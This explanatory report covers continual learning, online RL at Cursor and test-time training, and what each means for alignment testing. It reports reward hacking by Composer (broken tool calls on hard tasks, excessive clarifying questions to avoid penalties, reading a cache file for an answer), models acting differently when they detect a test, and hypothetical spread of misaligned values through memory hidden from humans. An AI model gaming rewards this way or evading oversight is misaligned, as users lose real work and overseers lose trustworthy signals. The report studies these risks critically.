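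Training a model on new tasks can sharply lower its performance on earlier ones. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on four customer-support tasks in sequence, starting with classifying what a customer wanted. With full fine-tuning, the score on that first task fell from 99.5 to 25.9 by the end of the sequence. With LoRA, the final score was 78.6. When full fine-tuning was repeated in the reverse order, classification came last and scored 98.9. The task that now came first scored 27.4, compared with 42.3 for a model trained on that task alone.

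LoRA preserves old abilities partly because it learns less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that even high-rank adapters did not match full fine-tuning when trained on large collections of code and mathematical text.

A common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), a study of writing one person's texts into a small model, describes narrow training without replay as an established cause of lost general ability, including the ability to follow instructions. It attributes the loss to how the model is trained rather than to its size, so a larger model would not necessarily avoid it. The loss matters for alignment claims because developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests in the same late stage of training.

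Replay is awkward for a personal agent. Lin and colleagues point out that the amount of old material to rehearse grows with the agent's experience. The owner would also have to let the system keep years of private conversations. A design that deletes its logs at every update has no earlier conversations left to replay.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the interference by limiting each update to a few weights. In their model, a memory layer replaces one of the ordinary components. The memory is a table with a million slots, each with a key and a value, both lists of learned numbers. For every word fragment, the layer makes four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the input and combines their values into an output.

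Their method, sparse memory finetuning, trains only the values in selected slots. The best slots to change are those that the new information uses heavily but general text rarely uses. To find them, the researchers recorded which slots the model used on 1,000 batches of general web text. They then gave each slot a score:

score = (share of the new batch's lookups) × log(1001 / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of general batches that used the slot. If all 1,000 batches used a slot, the logarithm is log(1), or zero, so the slot's score is zero however much the new information relies on it. If only nine batches used it, the logarithm is about 4.6. The system trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves all other weights unchanged.

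In the main test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with each training batch made up of many paraphrases of a single fact. Afterwards, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, although the sparse method had learned the new facts equally well. Using a small adapter such as LoRA therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting when training is narrow and the updates are large enough to teach the material.

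Lin and colleagues gave each method the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) that suited it best, so the choice of optimizer might explain the differences in forgetting. They report that sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods shared one optimizer. When they ran full fine-tuning with the sparse method's optimizer, the setting that learned the most trivia left a NaturalQuestions score of 0.01, compared with 0.14 at the gentlest settings, which learned much less.

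Sparse updating gives an auditor a useful starting point, because comparing the adapted model with the base model would show exactly which slots had changed. But it does not bound the total change, since a thousand updates of 500 slots each could alter up to half of the million slots, and the method sets no fixed limit on how far each value can move.

The method also protects only the memory slots that the background text uses. The model forgot more when the researchers used the trivia questions themselves as the background instead of general text. By the same reasoning, the method could overwrite a slot that helps the model refuse dangerous requests if the new material uses that slot and such requests rarely appear in the background. A developer could add refusals to the background text, but Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning. They acknowledge that looking facts up in stored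 documents is the natural solution for such tasks today, and hope that sparse updates will eventually help with skills such as programming.

### Drift in three small models

*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) tracks drift in three models small enough for a laptop. Each had about a billion parameters and a single rank-8 adapter. The researchers trained the adapter on classifying statements by central banks, then on school science questions and finally on arithmetic problems, with 500 examples per task and no replay. The tasks were standard benchmarks rather than one person's data, so the study is about the mechanics of sequential updating.

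After each stage, the researchers tested the model on all three tasks. They also gave it a fixed set of reference prompts that it never trained on, and compared its predictions for the next word fragment with those of the base model, which they recovered by switching the adapter off. Their measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

drift = average over prompts of Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

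The sum runs over every possible next fragment y. The adapted model gives y the probability p(y), and the base model gives it p₀(y). The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

| Model | Arithmetic, base model | Arithmetic, after training on it | Final average on three tasks | Final drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.371 | 0.136 | 0.320 | 8.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.506 | 0.243 | 0.485 | 3.80 |
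| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.371 | 0.379 | 0.591 | 3.27 |

Two of the models became much worse at arithmetic after training on it, possibly because the training answers were bare numbers and the models stopped working through the problems step by step. Gemma also lost an average of 0.193 in accuracy on the two earlier tasks, whereas Qwen gained 0.030.

Qwen's predictions moved far from the base model's, yet its overall accuracy rose, so drift is not the same as damage. Across 18 checkpoints from two task orders, greater drift went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). In the reversed order alone, however, the correlation was −0.29, which could easily be due to chance. Paula and colleagues therefore regard drift as a useful warning sign but think it needs more validation before anyone uses it to decide when to stop or reverse an update.

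All three models received the same training data and settings, but the results ranged from improvement to serious decline. A claim that an update rule is safe therefore has to specify the base model, because evidence that the rule is safe for Qwen would be only weak evidence that it is safe for Gemma.

### Models that write their own training data

In the systems of Wang and Lin, people designed the procedure that turns experience into training data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave part of that job to the model in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using a method called SEAL. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which may restate the information in several forms and specify training settings. Fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the weights persistently.

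In SEAL, the model learns to write better self-edits through reinforcement learning. It produces candidate edits, and the system applies them and tests each updated model. Edits that lead to higher scores become more likely in future. A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system. SEAL permits only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies.

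Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on absorbing new knowledge and learning tasks from a few examples, and describe the results as a promising step toward models that direct their own adaptation. The reward alone does not prevent forgetting, because it depends on the updated model's performance on the chosen test. An edit that damages another ability lowers the reward only if the test also covers that ability.

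SEAL makes it harder to argue that an alignment claim holds after every permitted update. When engineers write the update rule, a tester can study it separately from the model. In SEAL, the model's own output is part of the rule, and each update may change the kind of training data the model writes next. A tester would have to examine how the model trains itself as well as how it answers users, and repeat both checks as the weights change.

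### What the owner's job rewards

None of these experiments shows an agent's values changing. The concern that they might change is based on arguments. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series from the research group Aether, describes two ways this could happen with only one owner.

The first route is the incentives of the agent's job. Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on, remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good conduct. After release, an agent that keeps learning trains on whatever its owner asks it to do and is rewarded for succeeding at it. The essay compares this to the effect of jobs on people. Employees who must bill by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. The essay cites the homework student as arguably an example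 of poor incentives in existing research. It adds that tasks lasting weeks might strengthen an agent's tendency to start from an outcome and work back to whatever actions achieve it.

The argument depends on whether the agent learns a skill for one job or a disposition that carries over to others. A salesperson can learn to persuade customers and still be honest with friends, and an agent that writes casually for one student may have learned only to write casually. But researchers have observed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to misbehaviour elsewhere, and this gives some reason to expect wider effects. Testing an agent like the homework student's on unrelated questions about honesty, before and after training, would give more direct evidence.

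### Reflection that lasts

The second route begins with the agent's own reasoning. A developer may train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims sometimes conflict. When resolving a conflict, the agent might conclude that one aim should always come first. The essay connects this to value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for reinterpreting existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians, for example, start from ordinary moral intuitions and arrive at the view that only total welfare ultimately matters.

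A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends. An agent that stores its experience in weights could keep it and apply it to every later task. This change could happen without a bad owner or a badly chosen reward. It might be an improvement, since a person's values can become more coherent through reflection, but the developer would not have tested the result.

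Agents might not reflect on their goals at all. Someone can think carefully about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching, and developers may deliberately build agents that do not question their instructions. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and that agents could ask the same kind of question about higher goals. Some developers also encourage reflection. In its constitution for the Claude models, for example, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its expectations about reflection.

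The update rule would affect which of the agent's conclusions last. In OpenClaw-RL, side requests such as organizing memory produce no training data, so reflection that occurred only in those requests would not directly change the weights. Reflection in a main response could change them if the owner reacted well to that response. The owner might be pleased with the finished task and never notice the reasoning that training reinforced.

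### Whether a trained character would hold

Developers already give models stable traits and values through what the essay calls character training. If those traits are deep enough, months of ordinary work might change an agent's habits without making it less honest, and reflection might lead it to reaffirm its values. The essay expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve and make a model's character harder to override, even with a lot of further fine-tuning. It also suggests that developers could require a short daily session of character training before the agent returns to work.

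The experiments on forgetting give some support to daily character training. In the customer-support study, a fully fine-tuned model was almost perfect at customer classification when it learned that task last, but lost most of the ability when it learned the task first. Character training normally happens before release, so later lessons may overwrite it in an agent that keeps learning. A daily session would make it the most recent lesson again, but might overwrite some of what the agent had learned about its owner. A strong character may also resist overwriting in ways that a narrow skill does not. To find out, researchers would need to train agents for months with owners whose jobs reward dishonesty, and compare agents that receive daily character training with agents that do not.

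## One shared model retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI, uses a different design commercially. Its model, Composer, is an agent that reads a programmer's files, edits code and runs commands. Composer learns from the reactions of many users at once, and they all receive the updated model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method and wrote that Cursor could release a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, as often as every five hours.

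### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In September 2025 Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave the company a great deal of data about which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

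0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and staying silent otherwise. Each update then moves the weights in the direction

average of R × ∇ log p(a | s, W)

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, R is the reward, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights W to make that action more probable. A negative reward reverses the direction.

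The average is a reliable guide only if the actions came from a model with those same weights. After one update, the stored data describes the previous model. Suppose Tab used to make a certain useless suggestion 90% of the time and now makes it 10% of the time. The old data would still contain many rejections, and further training on it would keep making the suggestion less likely even though it was already rare. In the later post on Composer, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that stale data makes this overshooting more likely.

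To get fresh data, Cursor has to release each checkpoint and see how people respond, so release is a step in training. For Tab, one round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Such short rounds leave little time for testing. A developer who wanted a week of tests before each release would have to train on old data in the meantime or update the model only once a week.

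### From a conversation to a new checkpoint

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. According to Jackson and colleagues, it is much easier to simulate the programmer's computer than the programmer, and learning from real users avoids the problem. One cycle for Composer runs as follows:

1. Software on users' machines records how they respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
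3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests.
5. If there is no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' responses to it feed the next cycle.

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, gave more details on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The rewards come from signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an output. In simulated training, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program compares the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt per request, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch. People also stop using a bad model, so Cursor has to make Composer good by other means before it can learn from users.

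The tests in step 4 include CursorBench, which the Cursor Research Team describes in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task has a 390-character description and requires changes to 181 lines of code. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, unnecessary editing, code quality and responses to interruptions. All of these tests measure how well the model serves a programmer. They don't cover refusing to write malware or being honest about failed work, so a pass is weak evidence for an alignment claim that covers such behaviour.

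Cassano also said that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently there. That could make any test before release misleading. Cursor reduces the risk by running its tests on a copy of the software its customers use.

### What the company measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The post reports three changes:

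| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These figures are the company's own, published without the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. They suggest a modest improvement in what users noticed. An edit can stay in the code because it is correct or because nobody has found the bug yet. Complaints can fall because the model has become better at its job or merely more agreeable, and the measure would not distinguish between these causes.

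### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or use the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these examples never received a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and a hard task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Training therefore made real attempts at hard tasks less likely and broken calls more likely. Cursor corrected this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

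In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too often, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

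The second case is especially relevant to alignment claims because the behaviour looked like caution. A reviewer who read a few conversations might have approved of every question. The problem was visible only in how often the model asked questions across many conversations and over time. Testing a single checkpoint would have shown that it asked somewhat more questions than the previous one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they complain, and each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives some support to the point about simulations. In simulated tasks that required rebuilding a deleted feature, the model recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file instead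 of working it out. There was no user to object, and Cursor's engineers found the shortcut with automated monitoring.

The argument about real users works for failures that soon annoy them. Composer receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Users also don't complain about outputs they wanted, even if others would object to them. Fazl Barez's hypothetical CodeBot, which refuses less often because users dislike refusals, would get fewer bug reports as it got worse. Jackson and colleagues give no figures on refusals, so it is unknown whether live training affected Composer's refusals.

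### What the name Composer covers

One checkpoint every five hours is 4.8 a day, or about 1,750 a year. This is a maximum, because some checkpoints presumably fail the tests and Cursor may not always run the cycle at full speed. In the notation for adapted copies, the change Δ no longer depends on the user u, only on the time:

W(t) = W₀ + Δ(t)

Composer's weights vary mainly over time, whereas personal adapters vary between users. Two people who use Composer at the same moment generally have the same weights, except during A/B tests, which require at least two live versions. But one person who uses Composer on Monday morning and again on Friday morning could be using versions 19 checkpoints apart.

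As with any pooled learning, a tester can examine the one set of weights that nearly everybody uses, but here the results go out of date quickly. If an outside institute took two weeks to test a checkpoint, Cursor could release 67 more in that time.

Step 4 provides some continuity, because every checkpoint has to pass tests before release, but how much depends on which version Cursor compares each checkpoint with. If each checkpoint only has to match the one before, and the tests don't detect a loss of a tenth of a percentage point, a hundred checkpoints could lose ten points in total, in about three weeks, without any of them failing. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed earlier version would catch this loss, but not changes in behaviour that the tests don't cover. Jackson and colleagues mention no limit on how far live training can move the weights in total.

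An alignment claim about "Composer 1.5" is therefore incomplete without a date or a checkpoint number. Saved checkpoints would also help investigators, who would need the weights that produced a harmful output. A model the size of Composer 2 takes up roughly 1 TB, so full copies of a year's 1,750 checkpoints would need about 1,750 TB. But *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that the difference between successive versions in its simulated training compressed to a few gigabytes. If live updates are similar, at 5 GB each, a year of them would need less than 9 TB.

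### How one user's reactions reach everyone

When a user of a personal agent rewards a bad habit, the habit stays in that user's copy, but in Composer it would enter the weights that everyone shares. Each update averages over a large batch, so one person's effect is normally tiny. If a batch held a million rated exchanges and one programmer contributed 100 of them, that programmer's share of the average would be 0.01%. The update mostly reflects preferences that many users share, because peculiar ones tend to cancel out.

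The dilution is weaker for unusual requests. If only a few dozen people ask for help with one type of industrial control system, their reactions provide most of the direct evidence about how Composer should handle such requests. A small group trying to change the model's behaviour would have its best chance with requests like these, particularly if the pre-release tests included nothing similar. This is an inference from how the averaging works, and Cursor has not reported any such attempt.

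Behaviour learned in some conversations has certainly spread to others. The clarifying questions started as responses that happened to avoid a penalty in particular sessions, and shared updates then made them more common for all users. This could happen without any user wanting it or Composer aiming to spread the habit. Fixes also reach everyone in the next release, once Cursor has corrected the reward or gone back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas a provider with a million individually trained adapters might have to check each one.

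### Whether values could spread the same way

Some researchers, including Alex Mallen in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, worry about a more deliberate kind of spread. Mallen imagines an AI that behaves well nearly all the time but in some contexts pursues a long-term aim that requires influence. Unlike most aims, this gives an instance a reason to make later instances share it. If instances have some lasting way to affect one another, such an aim is therefore more likely than others to be passed on, and a rare disposition could become common. Mallen's example is an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves notes about this in a memory bank that humans cannot read. Audits before release could miss the problem because the disposition would still be rare then.

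Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples of it. The nearest observations come from Adele Lopez's account, cited in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, of chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts online. Those prompts then called up the same persona in other people's chats, so the instances affected one another through text, without any change to the weights.

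Mallen counts periodic training on recent conversations as a possible channel, but makes an exception that fits Composer well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's reactions determine what training strengthens, so an instance has no intended way to pass a message to its successors. It would already have to be behaving strategically to influence its own training, and might need to coordinate with other instances. Even then, it is unclear how well it could transmit a specific conclusion.

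In Cursor's simulated training, the final reward applies to everything the model wrote in a session, including remarks unrelated to its success. If live training works similarly, it could reinforce an unrelated habit that appears alongside good work. The effect on a rare habit would be small, because the large batch dilutes one instance's influence just as it dilutes one user's.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* gives another reason to doubt the argument. The commenter thinks selection among text memories after release is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if training has not already produced power-seeking values, deployment is very unlikely to. This objection is less reassuring about Composer, which continues reinforcement learning after release. The commenter also accepts that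 the objection weakens if a developer works hard against such values during training and does nothing about them afterwards.

Training directly on the text of past sessions would give instances a more direct way to influence later models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a step in this direction. Cursor trained the model with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents. A later model can imitate what earlier agents wrote, whether or not a user rewarded it. There is no evidence that Grok 4.5 picked up any agent's values this way. Cursor released it as a new, named model, so testers had a fixed set of weights to examine.

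### Later versions and other developers

It is uncertain whether Cursor still retrains a model every few hours. Cursor did not mention real-time reinforcement learning when it announced Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5. It did train Composer 2.5 with short hints inserted into the context at the point of a mistake, much like those in OpenClaw-RL, but it described this as part of training before release. When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 (also reported in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), Cursor said it would continue to offer Composer 2.5. SpaceX bought the company in August, and on 30 November the program became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

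The base model may change too. Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* reports that Cursor's parent firm told congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. A future Composer could then keep the name but share no weights with the present one, a much larger change than a year of updates every five hours would make.

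Other developers can build the same loop with public software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes one for code completion that updates a model on users' acceptances and rejections of its suggestions while it is in use. The developer then A/B tests the updated model against the original and deploys it if its acceptance rate is higher. With acceptance as the only criterion, a model that had started writing less secure code would pass if users accepted its suggestions more often.

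Cassano expects the cycle at Cursor to lengthen eventually, because agents will work for hours before a user sees the result. Slower feedback would leave more time to test each checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, each trained on how that organization's programmers work. The weights would then differ between organizations as well as over time, and a test of one company's Composer would no longer apply to another's, even on the same day.

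## Test-time training for a single task or document

Every update to Composer stays in the weights until a later one replaces it. A change made by test-time training usually lasts for only one puzzle or one long document. Researchers use the term for two very different designs. In one, a program fine-tunes a finished model on the task, collects the answer and discards the new weights. In the other, the network's running memory is a small set of weights, so the model trains whenever it reads.

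### A new adapter for every puzzle

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trace the idea of training after the question arrives to a 1970s statistical method that fitted a separate model around each new case. Unlike a model with fixed weights, which has to be ready for any input, a model that trains on its input only has to be good at that one.

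For language models, the usual starting point is work on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model on each puzzle before it answered:

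1. The software holds back one pair and turns the others into a practice puzzle with a known answer. It does the same for each pair in turn.
2. It adds flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, up to 250 practice examples in all.
3. It trains a LoRA adapter on these examples for a small number of steps.
4. The adapted model solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and a vote among its answers selects two to submit.
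5. The next puzzle starts from the original weights with a new adapter.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on artificial puzzles solved 18.3% of ARC's public evaluation set, and 47.1% with test-time training and voting. The same method raised another team's model to 53.0%. Adding a system that writes programs brought the score to about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues also list a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, so other methods can reach high scores.

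The researchers then tried BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, with ten examples of each. Average accuracy rose from 50.5% with the examples in the context to 57.8% with test-time training. On one task, working out whether logical expressions are true, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Someone who had tested only the base model would have overestimated the adapted model on that task. None of the tasks calls for a refusal, so the results don't show how such brief training affects refusals.

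### Thousands of attempts at one problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied much heavier training to single research problems. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a problem that can be scored automatically, for example by a program's running time. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a rank-32 adapter.

In each of 50 rounds, the software picks eight earlier solutions, favouring those that scored well or that it has rarely built on. The model writes 64 new attempts from each. The software runs and scores the attempts, and one training step then adjusts the adapter. A full run produces 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

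Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. A researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution, so TTT-Discover gives each attempt the push

A = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR) − 1 − λ log(p/p₀)

where R is the attempt's score and β sets how strongly the training favours the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Measured against the average, their pushes would be −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the first two terms of the formula give about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training discourages even the middling attempt. In the last term, p is the attempt's probability under the current weights and p₀ its probability under the starting weights. This term pulls the model back toward its starting point, a restraint that the personal-agent experiments with OpenClaw-RL left out.

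| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an A100 processor, microseconds | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

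The method set records on most of the problems. It did not set a record on the second inequality, matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and did not beat the best human entry in a second programming contest. The untrained model, given the same number of attempts, also beat the earlier record on the Erdős problem, with 0.380906. But the untrained model's best time on the matrix program was 9,220 microseconds, so the weight changes made a large difference there.

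Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the trained model "merely a means" because they want only the solution it produces. People can still use that solution after the adapter is discarded. Contest organizers who reviewed the matrix program found that it stored numbers at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause instability in full-scale use. Anyone who runs such a program therefore has to check the program itself.

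### A running memory made of weights

The other design is meant to address how slowly transformers, the standard type of language model, process long texts. A transformer's attention mechanism computes and stores a key and a value for each word fragment. It compares each new fragment's query with all the stored keys and uses the values whose keys match best. The number of stored keys grows with the text, so each new fragment takes longer to process. Recurrent networks avoid this by compressing the text into a memory of fixed size, but they lose detail.

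Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, made the fixed-size memory a small model with weights W. For each fragment, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, using matrices that developers train before release and that stay fixed afterwards. The inner model then learns to produce v when it receives k. If all three are single numbers, its error can be written as the inner loss

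½(Wk − v)²

The slope of this loss with respect to W is (Wk − v)k, so a gradient step of size η gives the update

W ← W − η(Wk − v)k

If k = 1, v = 4, η = 0.5 and W starts at 0, the prediction Wk is 0, which is 4 too low, so the update raises W by 0.5 × 4 to 2. If the same pair appears again, the prediction is 2 too low and W rises to 3. A third appearance would raise it to 3.5. When the document ends, a reset returns W to 0 and erases the memory of the pair.

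In a real layer, k, v and q are lists of numbers and W is a matrix or a small network. After each update, the layer applies the inner model to the query and passes the result to the rest of the network. Sun and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba, the recurrent network they compared against, stopped improving with more text after about 16,000 tokens, while their models kept improving up to 32,000. The larger inner models were slow on current processors, and the researchers were unsure whether the benefits would justify the time.

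### How one training step becomes attention

Sun and colleagues proved that the simplest version of this training performs a calculation that researchers already knew as linear attention. The proof takes a few lines. Let the inner model be a matrix W, with the loss ½‖Wk − v‖². For the pair from fragment s, the gradient is

(Wkₛ − vₛ)kₛᵀ

where kₛᵀ is the key written as a row. Start from W = 0 and calculate the gradients for all the fragments at that starting point, which makes this batch gradient descent. The term Wkₛ disappears and each gradient is −vₛkₛᵀ. One step of size 1 on the sum of the gradients up to fragment t gives

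Wₜ = Σ vₛkₛᵀ

and applying this matrix to the current query gives the output

zₜ = Wₜqₜ = Σ vₛ(kₛᵀqₜ)

The product kₛᵀqₜ is a number that measures how well an earlier key matches the current query. The output is therefore the sum of the earlier values, each multiplied by its match. This is linear attention, which, unlike standard attention, does not turn the matches into shares that add up to 1. Sun and colleagues write the loss without the ½, which doubles the gradient, so they use a step size of ½ and reach the same formula.

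Suppose a text has produced the pairs k = 1, v = 4 and k = 2, v = 1, and the query is 3. Training sets W to 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6, so the output is 6 × 3 = 18. Attention gives the same output without a weight change in the calculation. It multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds the results, which gives 4 × (1 × 3) + 1 × (2 × 3) = 18.

The equivalence with linear attention is exact only under these conditions. In the earlier example, the second update started from W = 2 and reached 3. With batch gradients, both calculated at W = 0, it would have reached 4. Calculating each gradient at the latest weights gives a different mechanism, DeltaNet, which corrects what it has stored as well as adding to it. In a 125-million-parameter model, recalculating the gradients from new weights every 16 fragments reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next fragment,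 from 14.05 to 12.35.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extended the result to inner models with several layers, provided that the last layer is linear. Their equivalence is looser than the original because the inner model's earlier layers keep changing as the model processes the text. These layers determine how keys and queries match, so some of the weight changes remain in the attention formula. Their experiments also gave reasons to doubt that the inner training stores and retrieves facts. When they retrained a model with every inner update reversed, so that each step made the inner loss worse, its perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version. The surrounding weights had learned to compensate for the reversed sign.

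### One calculation under two descriptions

If any change of weights makes a new model, a network with one of these layers becomes a new model thousands of times in the course of a long document. But the simplest such network can also be described as linear attention, with fixed weights and a running summary of its context, like any other chatbot. The numbers and outputs are identical under both descriptions, so a rule that counts models by weight changes would give opposite answers for the same calculation, depending on which description an engineer preferred. Sun and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Tandon and colleagues note that Kimi Linear tested a refinement of DeltaNet, a system of this kind, at large scale.

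For an alignment claim, it matters more whether a tester can reproduce the change. In these networks, the change Δ depends only on the starting weights and the text the model has read. With F for the update rule and c for the context, Δ = F(c), and the output distribution is

p(y | x, c, W₀ + F(c))

A tester who has the released model and the context has everything in this expression. The update rule is built into the network, so testing the model on the same text runs the same updates. The original argument from test to use still holds if its second line is changed to "every instance starts from W₀ and applies F to its context".

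A temporary adapter for an ARC puzzle can meet the same condition, since it depends on the puzzle and some random choices during training. But the training program is separate from the model, so a tester who only questions the base model never runs that program. The tester would have to test the whole system, including the training.

### Training on the text of a book

The attention equivalence applies to inner models that learn to link keys to values. Tandon and colleagues instead train the network at test time to predict the next word fragment, the same task it learned before release. Their method, TTT-E2E (for end-to-end), changes some of the network's ordinary layers, so the change is harder to dismiss as a form of attention.

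The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it predicts each token, and after every 1,000 tokens it takes a gradient step on its errors, so a document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. The updates change only MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release. In a model with 760 million parameters, about 88 million (12%) can change.

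Before release, the developer trains the starting weights W₀ so that the model does well after the updates. With ℓₜ for the error on fragment t and Wₜ₋₁ for the weights at that point in the text, the training minimizes

average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

whereas ordinary training minimizes the average of ℓₜ(W₀). The starting weights can then concentrate on the beginning of a text, because later updates will take care of the rest.

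In a three-billion-parameter model, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 fragments, and at that length it processed the text 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling details. The researchers hid an item in a text of 128,000 fragments and asked the model for it:

| Hidden item | Full attention | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 0.99 | 0.06 |
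| Number | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Long identifier | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Compression keeps what helps predict the text and drops details that seem irrelevant, so such a model could lose a developer's instruction that appears only once, at the start of a long session. Training also took 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers do most of their training.

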